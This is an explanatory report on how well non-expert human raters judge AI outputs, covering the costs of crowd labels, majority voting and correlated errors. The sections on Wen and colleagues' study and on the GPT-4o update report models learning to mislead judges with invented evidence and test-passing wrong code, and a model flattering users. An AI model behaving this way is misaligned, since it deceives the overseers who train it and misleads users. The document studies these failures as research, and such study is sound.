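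About one image in seven was still mislabeled after that. If 74 novices were each right 65.3% of the time and made independent mistakes, their majority vote would be right on more than 99% of images. So most novices must have been misled in the same way on some images. Three specialists had agreed on the label of every image in the set, so the cells were not simply ambiguous.

Centaur Labs, the company that runs the labelling app, employs co-authors of all three papers, so it has a commercial interest in good results. Other teams report more mixed results. In *The Accuracy and Reliability of Crowdsource Annotations of Digital Retinal Images*, Mechanical Turk workers graded photographs of 84 retinas after a short exercise. They correctly identified 87% of the abnormal ones but only 71% of the normal ones. If workers this accurate screened a population in which 5% of people had the disease,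 about 86% of the people they flagged would not have it. *The application of crowdsourcing approaches to cancer research*, a review, cites one project in which volunteers classified tumour samples about as accurately as pathologists and another in which a crowd did not outperform medical professionals on 569 breast biopsies.

### Hard science questions

The gap is much wider when the judge needs knowledge that the item doesn't contain. GPQA is a set of 448 multiple-choice questions that specialists in biology, physics and chemistry wrote to be hard to answer by searching the web. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that highly skilled people from outside the field got 34% right, while people who had or were pursuing a doctorate in the field got 65%, or 74% after discounting questions that they later recognised as flawed. Those from outside the field spent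 more than 30 minutes per question on average, with unrestricted web access. Guessing among four options gives 25%.

These figures overstate the usual gap, because the question writers were trying to write questions that outsiders would get wrong. Comparing two worked answers is also easier than working out the answer from scratch, because one of them may contain a visible mistake. But a trainer who can't tell which answer is right still has to pick one, and will probably choose the one that reads better. Even the experts were right only 65% of the time, so a single expert's judgement on questions like these would be wrong about a third of the time.

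### A crowd that agrees with itself

Developers often check crowdworkers by measuring how well they agree with one another. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) shows how that check can fail, using a public collection of 1,600 news summaries written by 16 programs. Three experts and five crowdworkers each scored every summary from 1 to 5 for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance, following the same instructions.

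The experts' and crowdworkers' average scores were almost unrelated, with correlations between 0.006 and 0.072. Yet one crowdworker's scores correlated with those of the other four at about 0.62. The crowdworkers were therefore responding consistently to something real, but not to what the experts were scoring. The experts' scores distinguished good programs from bad ones, while differences between programs explained only about 1% of the variation in the crowdworkers' scores, no more than chance would produce.

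Narayanan found that the crowd wasn't simply rewarding length, since its scores were nearly unrelated to it, or giving a general impression of quality that matched the experts' overall view. Differences between the articles being summarised explained 11% to 16% of the variation in the crowd's scores, and the rest of the crowd's agreement is unexplained. Experts also saw one another's first scores before giving their final ones, so part of the gap between the groups may come from the procedure. The data don't show which group was right. But hiring more of these crowdworkers would not have given a developer the experts' idea of a good summary, because it would have made the average score more stable without bringing it closer to the experts' scores.

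This is only one collection, and few others publish the two groups' scores separately. Narayanan cites a similar result in machine translation. Freitag and colleagues found in 2021 that professional translators ranked systems quite differently from crowd workers.

### The 23% to 37% and 12% to 37% figures

Papers on training from comparisons often quote two ranges for how unreliable people are. Neither is a plain error rate for an individual.

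The 23% to 37% that Freedman and colleagues quote is a rate of disagreement. The lower end matches Stiennon and colleagues' *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), in which hired labellers chose the same summary as the researchers 77% of the time. The researchers agreed with each other only 73% of the time. The upper end matches Bai and colleagues' *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), in which crowdworkers agreed with the company's researchers about 63% of the time on average. These crowdworkers judged open-ended conversations, and were chosen mainly for how well they wrote and conversed with the model, not for how well they judged.

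Two people can disagree more often than either of them is wrong. Suppose that both choose between two options, each is right with probability p, and their mistakes are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so the agreement rate is p² + (1 − p)². If Stiennon and colleagues' researchers agreed 73% of the time, p is about 84%, so each would have erred about 16% of the time, not 27%. On the same assumptions, the labellers would have been right about 90% of the time. Their lead over the researchers could be chance, given margins of error of 2 points for the labellers' rate and 4 for the researchers'. If Bai and colleagues' researchers were also right 84% of the time, their crowdworkers would have been right about 69% of the time. The calculation fails if people tend to make the same mistakes, because shared mistakes raise agreement without raising accuracy.

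*Crowd-PrefRL* (Chhan, Novoseller and Lawhern, 2024) used the range of 12% to 37% to choose realistic error rates for simulated trainers. The range comes from Brown and colleagues' *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (2019), where Mechanical Turk workers watched pairs of Atari recordings and said which showed better play. These are true error rates, because the game's score shows which answer was right. But they are for the majority vote of six workers, after the researchers had dropped pairs with no clear majority, so individuals were probably wrong more often.

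The quoted range also leaves out the worst game, Enduro, a racing game in which majorities were wrong on 41.4% of pairs, compared with 11.9% in Breakout and 37% in Beam Rider. An agent trained on the Enduro judgements scored almost nothing. The Beam Rider agent still scored higher than the best recording it had learned from, so noisy judgements can be good enough to train on, although Brown and colleagues reported only the best of three training runs.

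### Length, confidence and polish

Trainers who can't check whether an answer is correct judge it by how it's written. In *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?* (2024), Kabir and colleagues compared ChatGPT's answers to programming questions with human-written ones and found errors in 52% of ChatGPT's answers. Programmers in their user study still preferred ChatGPT's answer 35% of the time, mostly because it was thorough and well written. They also overlooked its errors 39% of the time. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023), Hosking and colleagues found that crowdworkers noticed fewer factual errors in text with an assertive tone.

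When non-experts rate a fixed set of answers, mistaking length or confidence for correctness does limited harm, because only some wrong answers happen to be long or confident. Training an agent on their ratings removes that limit, because the agent shifts towards whatever raters approve, including mistakes that are hard to spot.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured this drift with human judges. They trained small language models in the usual way and had people assess answers from before and after training, without telling them which were which. In one task, 35 freelancers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to decide which of two answers to a question about a long passage was correct. The model had picked one and argued for it. In the other task, ten students of computer science or electronic engineering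 had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and could run it on their own test inputs.

| Task and source of the training reward | Wrong outputs that judges accepted, before and after | All judgements that were wrong, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward from earlier judges of the same task | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Reading, reward from public votes on chatbots | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
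| Programming, reward for passing two simple tests | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

Judges approved of the trained models' output 6 to 14 percentage points more often, although its correctness barely improved. In the first row, their error rate ended up above 50%. This is particularly bad for a developer who pools judgements, because each additional vote then makes the wrong result more likely.

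The trained models invented or selectively chose evidence that sounded better, and their arguments no longer contradicted themselves. In programming, the models were rewarded for passing the two easiest tests for each problem. Wen and colleagues chose this reward to imitate their judges, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a trial run. After training, wrong programs often passed every test the judges thought of. The programs were also harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so the judges had to rely even more on those tests.

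The judges spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests, so lack of effort doesn't explain the result. Between 71% and 90% of judges became less accurate, depending on the set-up, which rules out a few gullible people as the cause. When Wen and colleagues rewarded a model for actual correctness, its wrong answers misled people far less often, which suggests that the flawed reward was responsible.

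These judges had relevant skills, so the experiment is at least as much about time as about expertise. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, and someone reading 250 words a minute would finish only a fifth of one in three minutes. The official answers came from people with no time limit, so ordinary readers could evidently answer the questions given enough time. Wen and colleagues didn't test whether experts, or the same judges given an hour, would also have been misled. Their models were also very small by current standards. A more capable model could produce subtler errors, although it would make fewer of them on tasks this easy.

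### The GPT-4o update

A similar failure reached the public in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. Users soon complained that it flattered them and endorsed bad ideas, and OpenAI began withdrawing the update after three days. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It thought this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, had together weakened the main reward that had kept flattery in check. The other changes included fresher data and a different use of the model's memory of past conversations, and OpenAI had seen memory make flattery worse in some cases. User ratings were therefore one of several causes, and OpenAI did not publish an experiment separating their effects.

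Before OpenAI released the update, users in a small trial seemed to like the new model, but some of the company's expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no test for flattery that could have confirmed their concern, and it released the model. The vague unease of a few experts turned out to be better evidence than the approval of many users.

More recent work suggests that lay raters would have trouble seeing this fault even if asked to look for it. *What Users Cannot See* (Chi, Ganesan and colleagues, 2026) studied how GPT-5.6 answers people who describe something distressing, and distinguished comforting the person from endorsing the person's account of who was to blame. The model endorsed that account more when asked to act as a close friend and less when asked to act as a therapist.

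Two raters with clinical training and 94 members of the public then assessed a sample of these answers, with about three lay ratings per answer. The lay majority caught only 60% of the endorsements that both trained raters had marked (18 of 30), compared with 86% for comforting. Lay raters found the friend's and the therapist's answers about equally helpful, at 2.87 and 2.78 out of 4, so a developer who trained on those ratings would have had no signal against endorsement.

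Because the sample is small, the true detection rate could plausibly be between 42% and 75%. The trained raters also agreed only moderately on endorsement, so it is hard to judge even with training. Endorsing someone's account isn't always a fault, since sometimes the person really was treated badly.

### Helping the judge

A developer can make the judge's job easier instead of hiring a better judge. One way is to have an AI model write a critique that points out possible flaws before the person decides. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI found that people noticed about 50% more flaws in summaries when they had such critiques. McAleese and colleagues extended the idea to code in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024). Their critic caught more bugs than contractors OpenAI paid to review code, but it also reported bugs that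 didn't exist. Contractors working with the critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and raised fewer false alarms.

A critique can mislead people in the same way as an answer, since it is also persuasive text. Debate is meant to reduce this risk by having two AI models argue for opposite answers, so that each can win by exposing the other's false claims. The evidence on debate is mixed. In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish and colleagues gave people arguments for both answers under a time limit and found that the arguments did not help them answer correctly.

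Later experiments had better results with longer exchanges and debaters who could quote from a passage the judge couldn't read in full. Michael and colleagues used human debaters in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023). Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% of the time after talking to a single adviser who argued for the wrong answer half the time. Khan and colleagues used AI debaters in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), and human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% without help.

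These gains may not carry over to other tasks. In the reading experiments, a debater could settle a point by quoting the passage, and the software marked which quotations were genuine. In a dispute about a drug interaction or a physics derivation, a layperson often has no line of text to check. The judge then has to decide which of two confident experts to believe, and debate offers less protection against a plausible error that neither side notices.

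Another approach is to ask about each quality separately. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), crowdworkers who gave one overall preference between two answers agreed with one another 61.65% of the time. When they judged helpfulness and safety separately, agreement rose to 69.00% on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety. Part of the original disagreement probably came from people weighing the two differently. Higher agreement may or may not mean better judgement.

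Splitting up the work can help more. In *Learning Task Decomposition to Assist Humans in Competitive Programming* (2024), Wen and colleagues trained a model to break a program into pieces that a person can understand and repair one at a time. With this help, non-experts solved 33.3% more problems and did as well as unassisted experts.

Narrower questions aren't always easier to answer, though. Kentley and colleagues started with 31 narrow features of skin lesions. Even dermoscopy experts mostly agreed poorly on these, and the team had to merge them into broad groups before the labels were usable. Chi and colleagues split emotional support into nine behaviours for their lay raters, who still missed four endorsements in ten. Splitting a question helps when the rater can answer each part, but it doesn't remove the need for clinical judgement from items that require it.

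Non-experts can also make experts' work easier. The review of cancer research describes experts who assessed biopsy images faster and more reliably after a crowd had marked them up. In the ultrasound project, when at least 80% of the crowd agreed on a clip, the crowd's label matched the specialists' 96% of the time, so the specialists could have spent their time on the other clips.

Automatic detectors are a weaker safeguard. Wen and colleagues tested a method that uses a model's internal activity to detect bad output. It had worked almost perfectly on a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did little better than guessing on models that had learned to mislead judges through ordinary training.

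### When a non-expert is good enough

The most useful predictor of whether non-experts will judge an item well is probably whether the evidence is visible in it. *Measuring complex constructs in large-scale text with computational social mixed methods* makes this distinction for text. Any reader can tell what caused an illness from a phrase such as "because of", but a feature that has to be inferred from background knowledge may need an expert. In aerial photographs of birds, the evidence is visible. In *A framework for assessing reliability of observer annotations of aerial wildlife imagery*, volunteers counted 91% as many birds as experts did, and where both had marked the same bird, they agreed on whether it was a duck, goose or crane 99.4% of the time. The volunteers were worse at finding birds than at naming them. More volunteers per photograph might fix this, because different people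 may overlook different birds.

Extra non-experts are a poor substitute for experts when a task requires background knowledge. *Semantic segmentation dataset authoring with simplified labels* describes a medical imaging project that had one medically trained annotator. Adding three annotators without medical training improved the resulting model's score by 5.8%, while adding just one with medical training improved it by 9.2%.

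Non-experts need time to check even the faults they are able to see. They can confirm that a program handles an empty list only if they have time to try it, and they can't judge a passage they have no time to read. Rare faults should be checked separately, because a crowd can score well overall while missing half of the subtle cases. Judging is hardest when training has already rewarded the agent for pleasing similar judges. A pool that was accurate on an early version of the agent may be much less accurate on a later one, so a developer has to retest the pool as training goes on.

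The test doesn't need many expert hours. The ultrasound specialists took an average of 1.7 hours each to label 393 clips. A developer can have experts judge a few hundred items, including rare faults and wrong answers that look right, and then see how well non-experts judge each type. Non-experts will probably do well with an agent that books travel, since anyone can compare the dates and the price with the request. With an agent that prepares quarterly accounts, they could check that the figures match the source files, but an accountant would still have to decide whether a payment belongs in this quarter.

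## How many cheap judgements replace one expert's

Once a developer has tested non-experts on a few hundred items with known answers, their accuracy, p, gives a first estimate of how many of their judgements can replace one expert judgement. The number is much higher when the goal is to settle one particular comparison than when it is to add the same amount of information to a reward model. Both estimates are too low if the non-experts tend to make the same mistakes.

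### Majority voting

Suppose three trainers compare the same two answers, each is right 80% of the time, and the developer accepts the majority's choice. All three are right 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 51.2% of the time. Exactly two are right in three possible ways, each with a probability of 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 12.8%, which adds 38.4%. The majority is therefore right 89.6% of the time. For any odd number n of trainers:

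P(majority correct) = Σ C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k), summed from k = (n + 1)/2 to n

Here k is the number of trainers who are right, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k people out of n.

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published the theorem behind this in 1785. He assumed that there are two options, one of them correct, and that voters make their mistakes independently and are each right with the same probability p. If p is above one half, larger groups are more accurate, and their accuracy approaches 100% as they grow. If p is below one half, every extra pair of voters makes the result worse, so a single voter is the best choice.

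| Trainers voting | Each right 60% | Each right 70% | Each right 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.0% | 70.0% | 80.0% |
| 3 | 64.8% | 78.4% | 89.6% |
| 5 | 68.3% | 83.7% | 94.2% |
| 9 | 73.3% | 90.1% | 98.0% |
| 21 | 82.6% | 97.4% | 99.9% |
| 41 | 90.3% | 99.6% | over 99.9% |

A majority vote of three trainers who are each right 80% of the time nearly matches an expert who is right 90% of the time. Matching the expert takes nine trainers at 70% accuracy and about 40 at 60% (39 reach 89.8% and 41 reach 90.3%). Near 50%, the number needed grows with the inverse square of the margin over 50%, so it would take more than 160 trainers at 55%.

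Real trainers differ in skill, and a vote can be less accurate than its best member. Sheng, Provost and Ipeirotis (2008), in *Get Another Label?*, considered three people whose accuracies are evenly spaced. If they are right 60%, 70% and 80% of the time, the majority is right 78.8% of the time, so using only the best of them would be slightly more accurate. If their accuracies are 65%, 70% and 75%, the majority reaches 78.5% and beats all three. In practice the developer also has to find out who is best. *An Analysis of Active Learning Algorithms using Real-World Crowd-sourced Text Annotations* (2026) reports that methods that collected several labels per item from real crowd workers tended to beat methods that relied on a single best annotator.

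### The break-even price

Dividing the expert's price by the number of votes needed gives the most a developer should pay for each vote. The physician's comparison of two answers about drug interactions cost $91.67 in the earlier example, and non-experts who spent the same 15 minutes on it cost $10.41 each. If the physician's judgement is right 90% of the time:

| Non-experts' accuracy | Votes to match the physician | Break-even price per vote | Cost at $10.41 per vote |
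|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 3 | $30.56 | $31.23 |
| 70% | 9 | $10.19 | $93.69 |
| 60% | 41 | $2.24 | $426.81 |

Voting costs a third as much as the physician at 80% accuracy, about the same at 70%, and more than four times as much at 60%. A ten-point difference in accuracy affects the cost more than any discount the developer is likely to negotiate.

The developer can lower these costs by asking trainers one at a time and stopping when the remaining votes can't change the result. With three trainers who are each right 80% of the time, the first two disagree on only 32% of items, so the average is 2.32 votes per item. With nine trainers who are each right 70% of the time, the developer stops once five agree, which takes 6.9 votes on average and cuts the cost from $93.69 to about $71. The accuracy stays the same, but each item takes longer.

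In *Budget-Optimal Task Allocation for Reliable Crowdsourcing Systems*, Karger, Oh and Shah (2011) studied a crowd of anonymous workers who each do one batch of tasks and may never return. They proved that choosing the next questions based on earlier answers can reduce the number of answers needed by only a constant factor. Either way, the number in their model grows with the logarithm of 1/ε, where ε is the error rate the developer will accept, so reducing errors from 10% to 1% takes about twice as many answers.

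### Judgements that train a reward model

Training a reward model does not require a reliable verdict on every pair, although the prices above assume that the developer needs one. The training algorithm fits one set of weights to thousands of comparisons, so random errors on different pairs tend to cancel out, much as different voters' errors do within a pair.

Suppose a reward model has to learn that leaning further back is a slight advantage for a robot that is learning to flip. The clip with more lean is better in 56% of pairs, so trainers who never made mistakes would pick it 56% of the time. Trainers who are right 70% of the time pick it in 0.56 × 0.7 + 0.44 × 0.3 = 52.4% of pairs. Their errors reduce the margin over 50% from 6 points to 2.4. If p is the trainers' accuracy, the margin is multiplied by 2p − 1, which is 0.4 here.

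A smaller margin takes more judgements to detect, in proportion to the inverse of its square. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026), which deals with people comparing the outputs of two AI models, puts the number at about 2.63/δ², where δ is the margin over one half. A 56% win rate therefore takes about 731 judgements. Applying the same formula to the robot gives these approximate numbers:

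| Trainers' accuracy | Share of choices for more lean | Judgements needed, one per pair | Judgements needed if votes first bring each pair to about 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 54.8% | 1,140 | 1,140 (one per pair) |
| 80% | 53.6% | 2,030 | 3,490 (three per pair) |
| 70% | 52.4% | 4,570 | 10,200 (nine per pair) |
| 60% | 51.2% | 18,300 | 46,000 (41 per pair) |

The value of a judgement scales roughly with (2p − 1)², where p is the probability that it is correct. This is 0.64 for a trainer who is right 90% of the time, 0.16 at 70% and 0.04 at 60%, so one expert label is worth about four labels at 70% or sixteen at 60%. Matching the expert's accuracy on each pair by majority vote would take nine labels at 70% or 41 at 60%. The expert's advantage is smaller when the labels are used to learn a general pattern, because a single pair is weak evidence about that pattern even when it is judged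 correctly.

The break-even price of a non-expert judgement therefore rises to $51.56 at 80% accuracy, $22.92 at 70% and $5.73 at 60%, against the physician's $91.67. A developer who pays non-experts with 70% accuracy $10.41 per judgement spends about $42 for the equivalent of one physician's label if their judgements are spread over different pairs, and $94 if nine of them vote on the same pair. At that price, spreading non-experts' judgements over different pairs is cheaper than using the physician as long as they are right more than about 63.5% of the time.

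Having more trainers vote on each pair doesn't close the gap. In *Don’t Label Twice*, Dorner and Hardt (2024) studied how best to use a fixed number of noisy labels to find the more accurate of two classifiers (programs that sort items into two classes). They showed that a vote of three raises the factor 2p − 1 by at most half. A label's value depends on the square of that factor, so the voted label is worth at most 2.25 single labels but takes three to produce. They proved that a vote of any size falls short in the same way, and concluded that one label per item is best when the total number of labels is large. This also seems to hold for small numbers of labels, based on a search over nearly five billion combinations of settings. Their theorem is about comparing classifiers, but the same arithmetic of signal and noise applies here.

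Karger and colleagues arrived at the same square in a different way. They measure a crowd's quality by the average of (2p − 1)² over its workers, where p is a worker's accuracy. The number of answers needed per task is inversely proportional to this quality. If half the workers are always right and half guess, their average accuracy is 75% and the crowd's quality is 0.5. If every worker is right 75% of the time, the quality is only 0.25. The uneven crowd therefore needs half as many answers, but only with a method that gives more weight to skilled workers.

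The rule assumes that errors are random and symmetric, meaning that a trainer's chance of being wrong doesn't depend on which option is better or on anything else about the pair. A consistent preference for longer answers breaks this assumption. Because of the square, an adversarial trainer who is right 10% of the time also counts as much as one who is right 90% of the time, which holds only if the developer knows to reverse the adversarial trainer's answers.

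### Labelling again or labelling something new

Some experiments favour buying more labels for the same items over labelling new ones. Sheng and colleagues took 12 real data sets with known answers, flipped labels at random to imitate careless workers, and trained decision trees, which classify an item through a series of yes-or-no questions. On a mushroom data set, labelling new items worked better when labels were 80% accurate and the tree started with 50 items, but buying more labels for the same items worked better when labels were 60% accurate and the tree started with 100.

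The second result conflicts with the rule, probably because of the learner. A decision tree divides its data into small groups and can rely on only a few labels in each, so errors on different items are less likely to cancel out. A neural network that memorises individual labels can have a similar problem.

Other studies put the changeover between relabelling and single labelling near 80% accuracy. Khetan, Lipton and Anandkumar (2017), in *Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data*, proved that, with a large enough budget, labelling each item once is best when workers are right at least 82.5% of the time. That figure comes from the proof, and in their experiments single labels also did better at much lower accuracy. *ActiveLab* (2023), which used simulated annotators, found relabelling vital once more than 20% of labels were wrong.

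The best number of labels per item also depends on the pooling method. Khetan and colleagues' algorithm estimates each worker's skill by comparing the worker's labels with the predictions of the model being trained. In a test where only a fifth of the simulated workers knew the answers and the rest guessed, this algorithm did best with one label per image. A standard algorithm, which compares workers with one another, improved as the number of labels per image rose from one to five.

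Labels from real people support single labelling more strongly. Khetan and colleagues used the original crowd annotations of MS-COCO, a large collection of photographs. With a fixed budget of 35,000 annotations, they got the best results by labelling as many photographs as possible once. *Clean or Annotate* (Chen, Yu and Bowman, 2021) compared 12,000 texts labelled once with 4,000 labelled three times and settled by majority vote. The single labels gave better results in every combination of four language tasks and three model sizes.

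| Average score of three models | 12,000 items, one label | 4,000 items, three labels | 10,000 items, 1,000 of them relabelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting offensive statements | 81.5 | 80.4 | 81.6 |
| Deciding whether one sentence follows from another | 58.7 | 56.9 | 59.1 |

The differences are small, though. Voting used a third as many texts but scored only one or two points lower. *Drawing the Same Bounding Box Twice?* (2023), a study of locating objects in images, also found that repeated labels reduced performance very little at a fixed budget. A developer who needs some repeated labels to check on trainers can therefore buy them without much harm to the model.

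The last column of the table shows a compromise. Chen and colleagues used 10,000 labels on new texts, trained a model, and then used the remaining 2,000 labels on the 1,000 texts whose labels the model fit worst. This did about as well as single labelling or slightly better.

Choosing which items to relabel by disagreement alone works badly. Sheng and colleagues found that this method kept buying labels for a few contested items and never relabeled items whose labels were unanimous but wrong. A better method combined uncertainty about the existing labels with uncertainty in the model's predictions. When labels were 60% accurate, its accuracy averaged 79.5% over the 12 data sets, compared with 73.7% for adding labels to every item in turn. *Deep Active Re-Labeling* (2026) also found that selecting items to recheck was more effective than rechecking items at random.

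Buying several judgements per item can be better value when new items are expensive. Sheng and colleagues tested a case in which an unlabelled item cost three times as much as a label and labels were 60% accurate. Buying five labels for each item beat buying one on 11 of the 12 data sets and tied on the other. By the (2p − 1)² rule, a vote of three is better value than a single judgement once a new item costs more than roughly 0.7 times as much as a judgement at 60% accuracy, 1.0 times at 70%, or 1.7 times at 80%. Generating another pair of chatbot answers usually costs far less than having a person compare them. But a run on a physical robot that a technician has to reset may cost more than the judgement, in which case it makes sense to ask several people to judge the same run.

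A developer with several judgements per item doesn't have to reduce them to a majority vote, which gives a 5–4 split and a 9–0 split the same training label. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) describes majority voting as standard for training reward models, and also tests using each person's choice as a separate training example. In Sheng and colleagues' experiments, keeping the split did at least as well as voting when labels were 60% accurate, and made no difference when they were 80% accurate. According to Dorner and Hardt, Cheng and colleagues found that separate labels work better if the model's assumptions fit the data, but voting is safer if they don't.

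### Raters per item in a test

Developers also collect human judgements to test finished systems. Recent advice on how many people should rate each test item ranges from one to more than a hundred, mainly because disagreement among raters counts as error in some tests and is the thing being measured in others.

Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025), in *Forest vs Tree*, fitted a statistical model to five collections of real ratings and used it to simulate tests comparing two AI systems. For a collection of social media comments rated as toxic or not, they looked for the fewest ratings that would reliably tell the systems apart. Scoring each system against the majority's label took 2,500 ratings, with one per comment, while scoring how well each reproduced the full split of opinion took 1,000, with 120 people rating each comment.

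A thousand ratings at 120 per comment cover only about eight comments, which can hardly represent everything people post. Pandita and colleagues also did not have the budget to check their results on newly collected ratings. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024), another simulation based on real data, also found that collecting as many as 100 responses per item can make a comparison more reproducible than spreading the budget over more items. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) accounts for the habits that raters carry from one item to the next. On a set of chatbot conversations rated for safety, this raised the best number of raters per item from 40 to 100 and also raised the total budget.

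When a task has a right answer, a few raters per item work better than many. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) describes a project in which people checked explanations of what individual units in a neural network respond to, at $0.004 per rating. One or two raters per input gave the lowest expected error for most budgets, and the researchers chose two raters for each of 90 inputs, or $0.72 per explanation. Most feedback for training agents is closer to this kind of task, unless the developer wants the agent to reflect how opinion is divided.

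### When trainers make the same mistakes

Condorcet's condition of independence is the one that real trainers are most likely to break. Let r be the correlation between two trainers' errors on the same item, where 0 means that one person's mistake says nothing about the other's, and 1 means that they are always wrong together. The random variation in an average of n answers is then 1 + (n − 1)r times as large as it would be with independent answers, so n trainers count as roughly:

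n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent trainers

With r = 0.1, a fairly weak correlation, the formula gives:

| Trainers asked | Independent trainers they count as |
|---|---|
| 3 | 2.5 |
| 9 | 5.0 |
| 20 | 6.9 |
| 41 | 8.2 |
| 100 | 9.2 |
| 1,000 | 9.9 |

However many trainers vote, together they count as at most 1/r independent judgements, which is ten here. The tenth trainer adds about a quarter of an independent judgement and the twentieth about a ninth, by which point most of the benefit of voting has already been gained.

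How much correlation changes the earlier numbers depends heavily on p. At 80% accuracy, matching the 90% expert takes five trainers instead of three, and a very large panel would reach about 98%. At 70%, it takes 81 correlated trainers to match nine independent ones, which would cost $843 at $10.41 each, nine times the physician's price. Even 81 may be too few. If the chance of a correct answer varies between items according to a beta distribution, a common model for such variation, the upper limit for a panel of 70% trainers is just under 90%, so they would never quite match the expert. At 60%, the limit is about 74%.

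A correlation of 0.1 is realistic for at least one crowd. In Epping and colleagues' study of novices identifying blast cells, pooling about 74 judgements per image raised accuracy from 65.3% to 81.6%. A vote of about eight independent novices would have been as accurate. If 74 people count as eight, the correlation is about 0.11, and hiring hundreds more would have added very little. This estimate is rough because Epping and colleagues averaged stated probabilities instead of counting votes.

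This kind of correlation arises when some items mislead most people. Suppose that 85 pairs out of 100 are ordinary and 15 contain a wrong answer that reads better than the right one. Each trainer is right on 80% of the ordinary pairs and 20% of the misleading ones, for an average of 71%. The correlation is then 0.22. A majority vote of nine trainers is right on 98% of the ordinary pairs but only 2% of the misleading ones, or 83.6% overall, and adding more trainers could not raise that above 85%. Larger panels are also less accurate on the misleading pairs, where the developer most needs help. In the extreme case that Dorner and Hardt mention, people always judge some items correctly and always misjudge the rest, so voting does not improve accuracy.

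Asking the same person twice is riskier still, because a physician who has a wrong belief about a drug, for example, will probably give the same wrong answer both times. *Deep Active Re-Labeling* argues that repeated labels from one expert can reduce errors much as labels from several annotators would. That is true of slips, which a second look may correct, but probably not of errors that come from a wrong belief.

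Correlation is another reason to spread judgements over different pairs when training a reward model. With r = 0.1, nine judgements of one pair count as five, while nine judgements of nine separate pairs still count as nine if the misleading pairs have nothing in common. If the wrong answer is the longer one in every misleading pair, the model learns to reward length, and collecting more pairs only makes its estimate of that false preference more precise.

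In an experiment with AI-made labels, cheap judgements stopped adding value in this way. In *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, Mallen and Belrose (2024) trained a language model on correct labels priced at $1 and weaker labels priced at ten cents. The weaker labels came from a smaller language model, whose errors probably follow patterns in the text.

| Budget | Share of weak labels in the best mixture | Accuracy of the trained model |
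|---|---|---|
| $65 | 100% | 70% |
| $257 | 90% | 77% |
| $1,025 | 30% | 82% |
| $4,097 | 0% | 87% |

The weak labels were best for a small budget and useless for a large one. If each label had a fixed value, as in the (2p − 1)² rule, the same kind of label would be the better buy at every budget. Mallen and Belrose explain that once the model has learned nearly all it can from weak labels, the next dollar is better spent on correct ones. The prices were hypothetical and no people did the labelling, so a human crowd may stop being worthwhile at very different budgets.

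A developer can estimate r before paying for a large panel by testing trainers on items with known answers. If nine trainers who are each right 70% of the time reach 90% as a group, their errors are close to independent. If the group reaches only about 83%, r is around 0.1, and the developer would do better to spend the money for a tenth trainer on a new item or save it towards an expert.

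## Estimating each trainer's reliability without an answer key

Testing trainers on items with known answers requires someone to supply those answers, and for specialist material this takes up the expert time the developer wanted to save. A developer without an answer key can still estimate each trainer's accuracy from how often trainers agree, because those who are usually right tend to agree with one another, while those who guess agree with others only by chance.

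Suppose that Ana, Ben and Cleo compare the same few thousand pairs of clips. Ana and Cleo pick the same clip 74% of the time, Ana and Ben 58%, and Ben and Cleo 56%. If their mistakes are independent, two trainers with accuracies p and q agree with probability pq + (1 − p)(1 − q), which rearranges to:

2 × agreement rate − 1 = (2p − 1)(2q − 1)

The left side is 0.48 for Ana and Cleo, 0.16 for Ana and Ben, and 0.12 for Ben and Cleo. Multiplying Ana's two values and dividing by the third cancels Ben's and Cleo's terms, leaving (2p − 1)² = 0.48 × 0.16 / 0.12 = 0.64 for Ana. Her 2p − 1 is therefore 0.8, which means she is right 90% of the time. The same steps give 80% for Cleo and 60% for Ben.

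But 0.64 also has a negative square root, −0.8. With that root, Ana is right 10% of the time, Cleo 20% and Ben 40%, and the three would agree exactly as often as before. The developer can't tell the two cases apart by collecting more answers, and so has to assume that trainers mostly do better than chance.

### The best weight for a vote

Once the developer has an accuracy for each trainer, more accurate trainers' votes should count for more. If A and B are equally likely to be better before anyone votes, the odds in A's favour start at 1 to 1. A trainer with accuracy p votes for A with probability p if A is better and 1 − p if B is better, so a vote for A multiplies the odds by p/(1 − p) and a vote for B divides them by the same amount. If Ana (90%) votes for A and two trainers at 60% vote for B, the odds for A are 9 / (1.5 × 1.5) = 4 to 1. A is therefore better with probability 80%, even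 though B got more votes.

Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so each vote gets a weight of:

log(p / (1 − p))

| Trainer's accuracy | Weight of a vote |
|---|---|
| 10% | −2.20 |
| 30% | −0.85 |
| 50% | 0 |
| 60% | 0.41 |
| 70% | 0.85 |
| 80% | 1.39 |
| 90% | 2.20 |
| 99% | 4.60 |

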